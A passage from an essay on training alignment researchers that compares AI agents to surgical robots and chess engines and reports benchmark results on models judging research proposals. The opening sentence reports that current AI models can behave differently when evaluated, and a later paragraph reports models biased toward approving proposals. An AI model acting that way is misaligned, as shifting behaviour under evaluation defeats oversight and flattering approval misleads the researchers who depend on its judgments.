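Cosmologists don't change the sky by observing it, but current AI models can behave differently when people evaluate them, according to research cited by Taylor and colleagues. Cosmologists can also be wrong for a generation without doing much harm, whereas an alignment researcher may see the decisive evidence only after a developer has relied on her method.

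Some fields lacked such checks for a long time, and their students learned mistakes along with everything else, as Halsted's pupils did. The example of slow sciences therefore gives good reason to keep training alignment researchers and to copy those sciences' partial checks, but much less reason to trust what the trainees come to believe about systems that nobody has built.

### AI agents as surgical robots or chess engines

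Surgical robots left many residents with little to do because the attending no longer needed their help. AI agents would have the same effect on fellows only if fellows learn judgment from the tasks that agents take over and mentors stop giving them equivalent work. The first condition seems partly true. *What a Chess Engine Knows About Taste* warns that new tools are eroding the weeks of hard, detailed work from which mathematicians used to pick up tacit judgment.

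The second depends on which tasks the agents take. A surgical robot has one set of controls and one patient, so the resident can't operate while the attending does. A research fellow, however, can have her own agents. In TasteVal, every expert made all the decisions while an agent wrote the code. A trainee who worked that way would make more decisions in a month than if she programmed everything herself. But the experts had learned to run experiments before they had such help, much as the surgeons who now teach with robots first learned to operate without them. All 24 experts also used a channel for asking about the agent's progress, typically 28 times per attempt, while AI models that used it typically asked four questions. A trainee who has never debugged an experiment may not know what to ask the agent.

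The comparison becomes more worrying if mentors hand over the decisions to agents as well. A busy mentor has little reason to let a beginner design experiments when an agent does it more efficiently than an expert, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Surgeons have measured residents' time at the console, but nobody seems to have measured how often fellows still design their own experiments. A risk assessment of four leading AI companies, cited by Kanke, found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas, but beginners seldom set those agendas anyway.

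Chess engines helped learners because they were demonstrably stronger than any teacher and could evaluate a single move. An AI model could help trainees design experiments in the same way, where scores show that it is strong. A trainee could choose her next experiment, see what the model would choose, and run both. This is already feasible for problems like those in TasteVal.

There is no such engine yet for judging research proposals. On 92 pairs of proposals, each chosen because a researcher clearly preferred one of the two, other researchers agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Swapping the order of two proposals could move a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference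 submissions. Kanke reports that the models were strongly biased towards approval, so a trainee relying on them would not learn which of her ideas to drop.

Better models may close the gap with the researchers, but even a model that always agreed with them would only have learned their opinions, whereas a chess engine is tested by whether it wins games. To be as useful for training people on the larger questions in alignment as engines are in chess, a model would need a record of correctly predicting which methods would work, and people would need to be able to check that record without relying on the model.

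The mathematician's essay suggests a way for a student to use a model even if the model lacks good judgment. She asks it to develop the same idea in three ways, ranks the results, and explains to other people what is mediocre about its usual answer. Someone with better judgment than hers then has to tell her where she is wrong.
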